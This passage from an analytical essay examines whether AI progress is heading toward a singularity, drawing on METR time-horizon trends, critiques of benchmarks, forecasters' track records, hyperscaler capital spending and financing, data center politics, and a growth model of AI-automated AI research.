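Farmer and Lafond's formula, with the example's *σ* of 0.5 and a six-year record, gives a typical error over 20 months of a factor of about 2.1, and about a 1-in-28 chance of an overshoot as large as the real one. The drift probably changed, then, although this result depends on a *σ* chosen for illustration. METR also replaced many of its tasks between the two reports, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which described an earlier revision, reported that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. The two endpoints also don't lie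 on the new line, and the growth between them, from one hour to 27 in 20 months, is a doubling every 4.2 months.

Starting from 27 hours, the two rates give very different futures. A working week here is 40 hours and a working year 2,000.

| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 hours | 27 hours |
| November 2027 | 89 hours, about two working weeks | 272 hours, about seven working weeks |
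| November 2028 | 291 hours, about seven working weeks | 2,740 hours, about 1.4 working years |

Even at the slower rate, AI would be able to complete two-week tasks by the end of 2027. Sarma and colleagues name a similar achievement, AI completing multi-week software projects on its own, as a trigger for governments to revise any plan that assumes AGI is far away. The first premise of the argument for the default therefore matters even at the slower rate. The fast rate mostly affects timing, achieving in one year what the slower rate achieves in two.

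The bottom-right figure is the least reliable. The faster growth began about three years ago, and with *σ* at 0.5, a two-year forecast from three years of data has an error factor of about 2.5. That gives a range of 1,100 to 6,800 hours, before accounting for any ceiling. METR doesn't fit an S-curve because the data show no slowdown, and small differences early in such a curve produce very different ceilings. These are good reasons not to estimate a ceiling, but they don't show that none exists. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, growth at 27 hours would be less than 3% slower than a pure exponential, and no test could detect the difference. The growth rate would halve only at 500 hours, about a year and a half later.

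There is a specific reason to expect a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculated that time horizons were growing tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and attributed the difference to reinforcement learning. Developers could increase their spending on it very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't once it is a large part. The post therefore predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. In November 2026 the doubling time was 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not yet come.

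### Objections to the measure

Some critics think the graph reveals little about real work. The most severe, the writer Nathan Witkin, objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that the benchmark "tells us almost nothing" about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. Much of the complaint about contrived tasks comes from METR's own paper, which listed how its tasks differ from real ones. A program scores every task, which excludes open-ended work. The AI doesn't have to coordinate with anyone, resources are rarely short, and few tasks carry a penalty for mistakes.

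METR accepts this and has measured some of it. It found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when automatic checks scored it. Its two-hour tasks are meant to match what a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project could do in two hours.

The complaint about METR's human sample does not necessarily undermine the trend. If METR's professionals were all twice as slow as true experts, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. The trend would be wrong only if the error grew with the length of the task. METR is vulnerable to that objection because, in January 2026, it had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, mentions that one of the METR paper's authors has defended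 its central findings against the methodological criticism.

Noise was a bigger problem in 2026. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) found that the best models could already do most of the enlarged task set. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for one model, which covers more than a year of progress even at the fast rate. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, and it responded to the problem with the longer tasks in the November report.

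In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that the 50% threshold is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. He thinks reliability is the central weakness of generative AI. METR replies that 80% horizons have followed a very similar trend at a lower level, and that it expects the same at higher thresholds. Measuring a 99% horizon would take far more tasks, and very short ones. METR's reply is reasonable for 80%, where there are data, but a guess for 99%. An AI that succeeds half the time is useful when a person or a program can easily check its results, but not when a hidden mistake would be harmful.

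*General capability* (Lewis 2026) questions whether AI ability has a scale on which "exponential" means anything. A thermometer has one, since each degree is the same amount of heat. Benchmark scores can rank two models but don't measure how much better one is, because a small step in score may be a huge step in usefulness, or the reverse. Hours of human work are a better scale, since people already pay for work by the hour. But nobody knows whether going from day-long tasks to month-long ones is as hard as going from one-minute tasks to half-hour ones. A month-long project may need only more of the same skill, in which case the length of tasks AI can do could suddenly grow much faster, or it may need judgment that the shorter tasks never tested.

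METR has begun to test models' judgment. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, for its November report METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results are directly relevant to an intelligence explosion, because research includes choosing what to study, and reinforcement learning is hard to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm.

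Other evidence supports the shape of the trend but not its exact level. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with very different time horizons. *WeirdML Time Horizons* measured horizons on a separate set of machine-learning problems and found that a single curve fitted well from June 2023 to February 2026. But language models guessed how long the problems would take humans, so the paper's agreement with METR is only mildly reassuring.

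### Benchmark hours and real hours

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, tests the graphs more directly by comparing them with data from inside the companies. It reports that AI completes internal tasks at Google 80% of the time only when they would take a person about nine minutes. At OpenAI, the figure is 16 minutes after an adjustment for vague instructions and faulty tools. Estimates of METR-style horizons, projected from a general index of AI ability, are 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's. The task lengths in *AI 2027* are more than 100 times longer.

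If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would only delay the trend by about a year and a half, at 3.6 months per doubling. Naam mainly argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the graphs imply.

OpenAI's published figures can support a claim of either fast or slow progress. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that from March to October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If three and six hours represent the two ranges, a METR-style curve through these points puts the 50% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, at a little under an hour in March and about 2.4 hours in October. That horizon doubles about every five months, but it is less than a tenth as long as the one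 on the benchmark. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 17.

A curve drawn through two points is rough, but the October result is close to Naam's 16 minutes. It suggests that agents are getting much better at long tasks, while a persistent share of short ones still fail mainly for reasons other than length, such as missing context. This is mixed evidence for a singularity. The fast growth at 50% has extended to real research, which supports the trend. But agents that fail at about one in five quarter-hour jobs still need people to check their work and step in, so they have not automated research, although someone looking only at a graph of benchmark horizons would expect them to do so soon.

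### How the forecasters have done

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including Todd's own, and found that almost everyone's had been too low. Many of the forecasts came from LEAP, a panel the Forecasting Research Institute runs to collect predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (the people with the best records on geopolitical questions).

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
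|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, above most of the panel) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the panel's average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
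| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Superforecasters and the public made the least accurate forecasts of AI progress. AI experts did better, and company leaders were the only group that was mostly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what company leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months. The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

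Todd gives two reasons for the misses. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last or fall back to the older rate, so Todd often forecast something in between. Todd also treated equal percentage-point gains on benchmarks as equally hard, but early in a steady climb, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, because both double the score.

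Every forecast of this kind involves a choice between a long record of slower growth and a short record of faster growth, and people who know the data well still get it wrong. In January 2026, a forecaster who has since joined METR predicted that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model was then at about five hours, and the long trend implied somewhat less than 20 by year-end. A month later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* called the forecasts "much too conservative". METR's November figure was 27 hours, on different tasks, which suggests that the original guess wasn't far off.

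People who extend trends have also had clear successes. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that they had long expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 2026 or 2027. Alexander's evidence that this has happened is largely what startup founders said about their trading profits. The Forecasting Research Institute has better evidence. In July 2026, it found AI agents statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark, as de Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville, a professional forecaster, had written that the best models still couldn't compete.

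This record refutes the common belief that AI forecasts are mostly hype, at least for the past 18 months. But the hits and misses are not independent. Nearly all of them happened because growth stayed on the faster path, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. Sarma and colleagues concluded early in 2026 that the field had too few resolved forecasts for anyone to judge how well calibrated it was. Results from one boom don't fill that gap, because forecasters who were too cautious during a boom may be too bold after it.

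Forecasters' correct predictions are as relevant to a singularity as their mistakes, because a singularity-style future requires a transformed society as well as high scores. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and it hasn't had one.

The same distinction reconciles Todd's and Naam's views of *AI 2027*. Todd calls it one of the most accurate forecasts and cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in the story. Naam finds its task lengths a hundred times too long. Todd relies largely on benchmarks and revenue, while Naam looks at how long a job an AI can finish without help inside a company. Naam's measure matters more for the next step in *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over research, and it is the one on which the story is furthest ahead of events.

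### What would break the trend

METR's next measurements will distinguish the two rates fairly soon. Starting from 27 hours, the time horizon would reach about 86 hours in May 2027 if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 49 hours if it doubled every seven. If several new models measured around 50 hours, growth would have returned to its old pace, as the LessWrong post predicted. If the best models were still near 30 hours, neither trend would have held. One model would not be enough to tell, because ranges can be as wide as 5 to 66 hours, and METR would have to keep its tasks the same between reports.

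If the gap between benchmarks and real work widens, the benchmark trend could continue but would be weaker evidence about the future. If benchmark horizons grow tenfold in the coming year while OpenAI's and Google's internal 80% horizons stay under half an hour, forecasters should stop treating the benchmark as a measure of research ability. If internal horizons instead double every four or five months, at 80% as well as at 50%, that would answer most of Naam's objection.

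If models improved at work that requires judgment, we could be more confident that the trend covers more than checkable tasks. METR's staff could repeat their test, and if they wanted to use a few of the AI-designed evaluations, that would be stronger evidence than another doubling on software tasks. If models spent another year improving at coding and mathematics but not at work that requires judgment, that would suggest a ceiling for methods that depend on automatic checking.

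Shrinking doubling times would be a sign of more than a continuing trend. A single drop, from seven months to 3.6, is as consistent with a new technique as with AI improving itself. If the doubling time fell two or three more times without a matching increase in spending, that would be hard to explain by new techniques alone.

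## Whether money, chips and electricity can keep growing

Compute drives much of the growth in what AI systems can do. Companies spend on chips, buildings and electricity, and developers use the resulting compute to train larger models and run experiments that lead to better algorithms. Both make the next model more capable, and customers then pay more for it, which helps to fund the next round. A shortage at any point slows everything after it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international bodies, says that progress could slow before 2030 because of shortages of data or energy, but could also continue or accelerate.

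### How much a compute slowdown would slow AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how much slower time horizons would grow if compute did. They use two equations. In the first, the time horizon *Y* depends on effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms *A*:

*Y* ∝ (*A* × *C*)<sup>*γ*</sup>

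The estimate of *γ* is about 0.45, so ten times the training compute with the same algorithms makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*<sup>1−*β*</sup> × *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>

Here *E* is the compute that developers use for experiments, *λ* measures how much extra experiments help, and *β* measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of algorithms, which is proportional to *E*<sup>*λ*</sup>/*A*<sup>*β*</sup>. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles into growing at *λ*/*β* times the rate of *E*, because only then does this ratio stay constant. If training and experimental compute also grow together,

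growth rate of *Y* = *γ* × (1 + *λ*/*β*) × growth rate of compute.

With *λ*/*β* at about 0.95, the multiplier is roughly 0.9. Because this multiplier is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would then double every 7.2 months, which is close to METR's old trend.

The equations assume that compute alone limits algorithmic progress. Adding human researchers changes little, since halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Leaving out AI systems that do research matters much more. If they could keep finding better algorithms without more compute, AI progress could speed up while spending stayed flat. Whitfill and colleagues say they assume this cannot happen, so their result is not evidence against it.

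The first equation was tested on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in size. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon rose almost linearly with compute, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation within each family and test. The line flattened somewhat at the top. If this flattening is real, a compute slowdown would slow the horizon's growth more than the main model implies.

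Whitfill and colleagues then applied OpenAI's spending plans, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. This would delay the date when AI completes month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033, and the date when it completes them 80% of the time by about seven years. The delays are longest for long tasks because AI would still be far from completing them when the slowdown began. These dates are now outdated. At METR's latest rate, AI would complete tasks that take a working month half the time around September 2027, before the slowdown starts.

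The latest rate is also hard to explain with the compute model. With a multiplier of 0.9, doubling every 3.6 months requires developers' research compute to grow about fourteenfold a year, but the industry's spending has less than doubled annually. Developers may have taken a larger share of new chips, but reinforcement learning, which the LessWrong post on time horizons proposed as the cause, probably explains more of the difference. The compute model therefore seems to fit the older, slower growth better than the recent burst. That burst could fade while compute keeps growing, or continue for a while after compute slows.

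### What the companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent Alphabet do most of the building. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the four companies' combined forecasts of their own 2026 capital spending at $720–740 billion, up from about $640 billion in January. They spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier.

| Company | Capital spending, third quarter | Cash from operations, third quarter | Own forecast for 2026 |
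|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.9 billion | $42.4 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $42.3 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $39.4 billion | $58 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | less than its spending | $135–145 billion |

Operating cash flow is the money a company's ordinary business brings in before any investment. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, found that these four companies and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital projects in the first nine months of 2026 and took in $542.9 billion from operations. This was the first time their spending had exceeded their cash flow in data going back to 2011. A year earlier, they had $143.5 billion left over. In the third quarter they spent about $230 billion against $199 billion of cash, according to Binance Research figures in CryptoPotato's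 *Big Tech Spent $230B on AI* (2026).

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, had predicted the crossing from the companies' filings. Since 2023 their capital spending had grown by about 70% a year and their operating cash flow by about 23%. Extending both trends put the crossing in the third quarter of 2026, almost exactly when it happened. This extrapolation worked over a few months, but it must fail over a few years, because spending cannot keep growing so much faster than cash flow.

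The companies are paying the difference by borrowing, issuing shares and cutting share buybacks, which fell by 83%. Amazon raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt in the third quarter. *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Microsoft sold its first dollar bonds since 2017, although its operations still cover its spending. All five companies remain profitable because accounting rules spread the cost of a server over the years it is in use.

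For 2027, the companies promise spending that will "increase significantly" or be "meaningfully more". Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion is likely for the four, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) extrapolated the large cloud companies' spending to more than $1 trillion. A rise from $730 billion to $1 trillion would be growth of 37%, about half the recent rate, though forecasters treat the $1 trillion figure as a sign of acceleration.

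### What 70% a year would mean by 2030

If the four companies' capital spending grew by 70% a year from $730 billion, it would reach 730 × 1.7<sup>4</sup>, or about $6.1 trillion, in 2030. That is about a fifth of current US gross domestic product (GDP), which is a little over $30 trillion. All private investment in the United States today, including houses, factories and software, is a slightly smaller share of GDP.

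The five companies could not pay for that from their own businesses. If their operating cash flow kept growing by 23% a year, it would reach roughly $1.7 trillion in 2030, and they would need to raise more than $4 trillion from investors that year. Companies had issued about $419 billion of AI-related dollar bonds in 2026 by mid-October, 90% more than in all of 2025.

AI revenue is growing fast enough to make a smaller boom look reasonable. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion in May 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI together passed $100 billion by July. But about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of about six years. At that ratio, the equipment bought in 2030 alone would have to earn about $660 billion a year to cover its cost, not counting electricity,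 staff or interest, and equipment bought earlier would have to cover its own cost too. Revenue could grow that much in four years, since Anthropic's grew fivefold in five months, but the whole industry would have to sustain nearly the pace of its most successful company.

Investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Continuing the trend to 2030 would require a far larger share. Some of the benefit goes to other countries. South Korea's exports more than doubled in the year to November, and computer chips accounted for a large share of the increase, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

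If AI made the economy grow much faster, which may happen, $6 trillion would be affordable. But using that growth to justify the spending assumes the explosion in AI's abilities that the spending is supposed to produce. Without faster economic growth, the 70% annual growth in spending will almost certainly end before 2030, though it is unclear how sharply.

Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect spending by the largest cloud companies to rise from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then level off at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But these analysts have recently been too cautious. Their forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026).

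Total compute would grow even if spending stayed flat, because each year's money adds new chips to those already running. Suppose a chip lasts six years, companies spend a constant share of their budgets on chips, and a dollar buys 30% more compute each year. The last two assumptions are only illustrative. Vanguard's spending figures then give the growth of total compute, and Whitfill and colleagues' rule gives the effect on time horizons.

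| Capital spending after 2026 | Spending in 2030 | Growth of total compute in 2030 | Time horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing by 70% a year | more than $6 trillion | 2.2-fold | 3.6 months |
| Follows the analysts' forecast | $1.2 trillion | 1.5-fold | about 7 months |
| Halves in 2027, then stays flat | $0.4 trillion | 1.3-fold | about 11 months |

Under the analysts' forecast, compute growth roughly halves by 2030, which is the case Whitfill and colleagues describe. Frontier developers could avoid some of this slowdown for a few years by taking a larger share of AI compute, since Epoch AI finds that most of it probably doesn't go to them.

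### Whether investors will keep paying

When the cloud companies could pay for their data centers out of their own earnings, skeptical investors could do little to slow construction, even by selling their shares. Now that spending exceeds cash flow, lenders and shareholders can slow construction by refusing to provide more money or by charging too much for it.

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) argues, based on one company, that investors probably won't refuse to finance AI compute any time soon. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. By August 2026, Epoch AI could identify nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had provided for this.

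The largest deal, for $34.5 billion, shows how a young company can obtain such sums. Investors lend to a separate company created for the transaction, which buys more than a gigawatt's worth of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, who can claim the machines if the rent stops. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the deployment, guarantees $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The largest guaranteed part pays 5.75% interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5%, and will be repaid only after everyone else.

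A similar arrangement finances data centers. Five project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for Anthropic, and Google promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack, which rents the buildings, stops paying. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to repeat the chip deal enough times to support more than 20 gigawatts by 2028.

The case study shows that investors were willing to lend against revenue that didn't exist yet. It is weaker evidence of how they would behave in a downturn, because the guarantees come from companies that depend on the same boom. If demand for AI fell enough for Anthropic to stop paying, Broadcom and Google would be losing business too. Google could surely still honor its guarantees on these five projects, since Alphabet's revenue was $127.6 billion in the third quarter. But Alphabet also has $924 billion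 of future purchase commitments, so it can't guarantee everyone's debts.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4% on November 5, two days after the US midterm elections, erasing about $2.3 trillion of market value. By November 25 the index had briefly fallen 20% below its October record. *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (CNA, 2026) reports that the bonds of CoreWeave, which borrows to build computing capacity and rents it out, yielded almost 18%. The cost of insuring Alphabet's and Oracle's debts against default reached a record. Anthropic, which had gone public a week earlier, traded 11% below its initial price.

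Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* reports that 52% of the 169 fund managers Bank of America surveyed that month expected at least one of the largest cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 points. These are the opinions of investors who had just lost money, and the cloud companies themselves have announced increases. An 18% yield is stronger evidence, because a company that has to pay it can hardly build anything at a profit.

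Stocks also partly recovered. The S&P 500, a broader index, had fallen more than 11%, but by December 1 it was 5.3% below its record. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, was still down about 34%. Goldman Sachs strategists expect the S&P 500 to rise 17% over the next year.

Whether this is a bubble depends partly on whether anyone uses what the companies build. In the dot-com boom around 2000, telecommunications companies laid far more optical fiber than customers needed. An analyst in Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) argues that AI data centers, by contrast, are already busy. Google's cloud revenue grew 103% in a year, and Epoch AI researchers estimated in June that demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year while the capacity to produce it grew three- or fourfold. I think this is good evidence that customers want the capacity, but not that it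 will be profitable. Customers may want ten times as much at today's prices, but not at prices high enough to repay the lenders. Some of the demand also comes from AI developers who are spending investors' money.

### Chips, memory and electricity

Epoch AI thinks money is unlikely to be the immediate limit. The Information, a technology news site, has reported the opposite view, that capital has become the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive that a gigawatt of capacity can cost as much as $50 billion. The Anthropic deals suggest a similar cost of about $45 billion in debt. The two views may describe different companies, since Alphabet can borrow easily and still have to wait for equipment, while a small company like CoreWeave could find equipment but be unable to borrow the money for it.

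An AI chip is a package containing a processor and stacks of very fast memory, connected by wiring too fine for an ordinary circuit board. Few factories can do this packaging, and three large suppliers make most of the memory. In EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026), Intel says shortages of packaging, memory and other components held back its shipments. The commentator Alderson says the price of one common type of memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, and blames most data center delays on shortages of equipment, electricity and construction workers. New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026) quotes similar warnings from the investment bank Jefferies.

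These shortages make compute grow more slowly than spending. When memory prices nearly quadruple, part of a record budget goes to paying more for the same memory. High prices also encourage suppliers to expand, but new factories take years to build.

Epoch AI reports that since mid-2024 the record electrical capacity of a single AI data center has doubled every ten months, and the record computing capacity every seven. These rates equal about 2.3-fold and 3.3-fold growth a year, so computing capacity per watt has grown about 1.4-fold a year. If developers could get no more electricity, replacing old chips with new ones would still raise computing capacity, but at less than half the recent pace.

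*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) forecasts 33.8 gigawatts of new US data center capacity in 2027 in the 20 leading states, and builders have started on roughly three-quarters of it. It forecasts another 62.2 gigawatts nationally in 2028, but builders have not started most of that. Running 62.2 gigawatts at full load all year would use about 545 terawatt-hours, roughly 13% of current US electricity use. Data centers don't always run at full load, and some will generate their own electricity. Still, US electricity use normally grows by a few percent a year, and I would be surprised if all of this capacity arrived on time.

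The largest data centers go from empty land to operation in under two years. But Epoch AI points out that sites with a large grid connection, finished connection studies and permits are scarce, which is why Anthropic's project uses several developers in several states at once. Microsoft recently cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were delivering capacity to it late, not because it lacked money.

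### Votes against data centers

Permits became harder to get in November 2026. Voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centers and supported new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The most common type caps a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts, far below the 168 megawatts of computing load at the smallest of Anthropic's five sites. Many measures are temporary, though, and state law often protects projects that already have approval.

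The state elections matter more, because governors appoint the regulators who oversee grid connections and electricity prices. Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada from Republicans. The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026) calculates that these states have 37% of planned US data centre capacity, including 22.8% in Texas. The incoming governors of Texas, Georgia and Ohio have promised to pause data centre construction. Associated Press' *AI Data Centers Took a Beating* (2026) reports that 12 of 34 winning candidates for governor support bans or moratoriums and 32 support stronger rules.

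Opposition comes from both parties. Greg Abbott, the defeated Republican governor of Texas, had already suspended data center approvals, so his successor only has to keep the suspension in place. One investment adviser said in CBS News' *Midterm elections could zap the data center buildout, experts say* that this could stall 13 gigawatts. President Trump supports the industry and can veto federal limits, but he can't easily make a state issue permits.

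Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that pauses could put about 30% of the US capacity expected in 2028 at risk. If 30% of the 62.2 gigawatts that Barkin and colleagues forecast were lost, about 43.5 would remain, still more than they expect from the leading states in 2027. On these figures, voters could slow the growth of new construction considerably without reducing it. Companies could also move some projects to other states or countries. The votes also contributed to a sell-off of AI shares, because investors expected construction to slow, and the sell-off made borrowing more expensive.

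This complicates the claim that AI progresses quickly when nobody intervenes, because people did intervene here, mostly over electricity bills and water, with no plan to slow AI. Anyone who counts such local politics as part of the default future should expect compute to grow somewhat more slowly than the trend implies.

### What a crash would leave behind

A funding crash would stop projects that haven't started, which make up much of the capacity planned for 2028 and most of what is planned after that. Companies that borrow heavily to rent out chips would fail first. Frontier developers that lose money would have to cut costs, and the quickest way is to move chips from research to serving paying customers. Their research compute could shrink even while the world's total compute grew, and training runs that need tenfold larger budgets would be delayed.

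The data centers would remain, and Alphabet expects its own to last between seven and 40 years and its servers about six. If Anthropic defaulted on its lease, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the machines, and a buyer who paid less for them could charge less to rent them out. The methods, published research and any open-weight models people had already downloaded would remain too. Railways and optical fiber stayed in use after their investors lost money, although AI chips wear out and become obsolete much sooner.

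In the illustrative calculation above, total compute would still grow by about a third a year if spending halved in 2027 and never recovered. A doubling time of around 11 months would then take the time horizon from 27 hours to more than three working weeks by November 2028, far short of the 2,740 hours on the 3.6-month trend. The horizon would be shorter still if the crash also cut research compute.

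If no new chips arrived, algorithms would keep improving, but in the equations of Whitfill and colleagues the algorithms' growth rate would fall toward zero as ideas became harder to find. This assumes that AI researchers can't replace compute. If they can, the chips left after a crash might be enough for an intelligence explosion, so a crash can make a singularity less likely without ruling it out.

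### Figures to watch

The cloud companies will give firmer forecasts for 2027 when they report their annual results early that year. To stay on the 70% growth trend, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta would together have to spend about $1.24 trillion. A total near $1 trillion would confirm that growth has slowed by about half, as the analysts expect. If one of them cut its planned spending below its 2026 level and the others followed, forecasters should stop extending the compute trend altogether.

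Borrowing costs should show trouble earlier than spending plans, since companies can't quickly cancel what they have ordered. If frontier developers could raise large sums without guarantees through 2027 at about the 8.5% that lenders charged Anthropic for such debt, Epoch AI's optimism would deserve more weight. Several months of rates like CoreWeave's, or a failed sale of guaranteed debt, would suggest that investors had reached the limit of what they would lend.

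Revenue should be compared with the equipment's annual cost, not with announcements. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic would have to more than double each year for several years to support anything close to the trend. If it grew by only 50% in 2027, even flat spending of over $1 trillion a year would be hard to justify.

The best signs of physical limits are how much of the 2028 capacity builders have started by mid-2027 and whether Texas is issuing permits again. Memory prices matter too, because lower prices would let the same budget buy more compute.

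If compute growth halves and METR's time horizon still doubles every three or four months, most of the progress must be coming from better algorithms. Funding limits would then matter less, and this would be the strongest reason yet to take software-driven acceleration seriously.

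## Whether AI research done by AI turns steady growth into a singularity

Better algorithms could keep AI advancing even if spending on chips levelled off, so it matters who finds them. Current trends would not bring a singularity just by continuing, however fast they are, because a singularity requires doubling times that keep shrinking. The main reason to expect doubling times to shrink is that AI systems may take over the research that improves AI.

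### How the feedback works

If an AI system could do AI research, a company could add researchers by running more copies of it instead of finding and training people. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's chips could run a workforce of about 20 million, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate divides the roughly 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) that the chips can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 tokens that AI agents produced in test runs of up to eight hours on AI research tasks. It assumes that an AI as good as an expert would take no more computing power to run than today's models.

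Each gain in efficiency would then enlarge this workforce without any new chips. Economists describe the result with the equation that Whitfill and colleagues used for algorithms, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for the growth of knowledge:

growth rate of *A* ∝ *R*<sup>*λ*</sup> × *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *A* is the quality of AI software, which in the simplest version is the amount of work a chip does in an hour. *R* is research effort, meaning the work of human or AI researchers, whereas Whitfill and colleagues counted only experiments. As before, *λ* measures how much extra effort helps, and *β* how quickly ideas get harder to find.

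While people do the research, *R* doesn't depend on *A*. A staff that grows at a steady rate produces steady growth in *A*, and a staff of constant size produces ever slower growth. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *R* rises in proportion to *A*, and the equation becomes

growth rate of *A* ∝ *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

Growth now speeds up as the software improves if the returns to research, *r* = *λ*/*β*, are above 1. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce.

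When *β* is 1 and *r* is 1.2, doubling *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take only about 7.7 times as long as the first. When *r* is 0.8 instead, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. The table starts from a first doubling of 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software now takes to double training efficiency.

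| | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Fifth doubling | 7.8 months | 4.5 months | 2.6 months |
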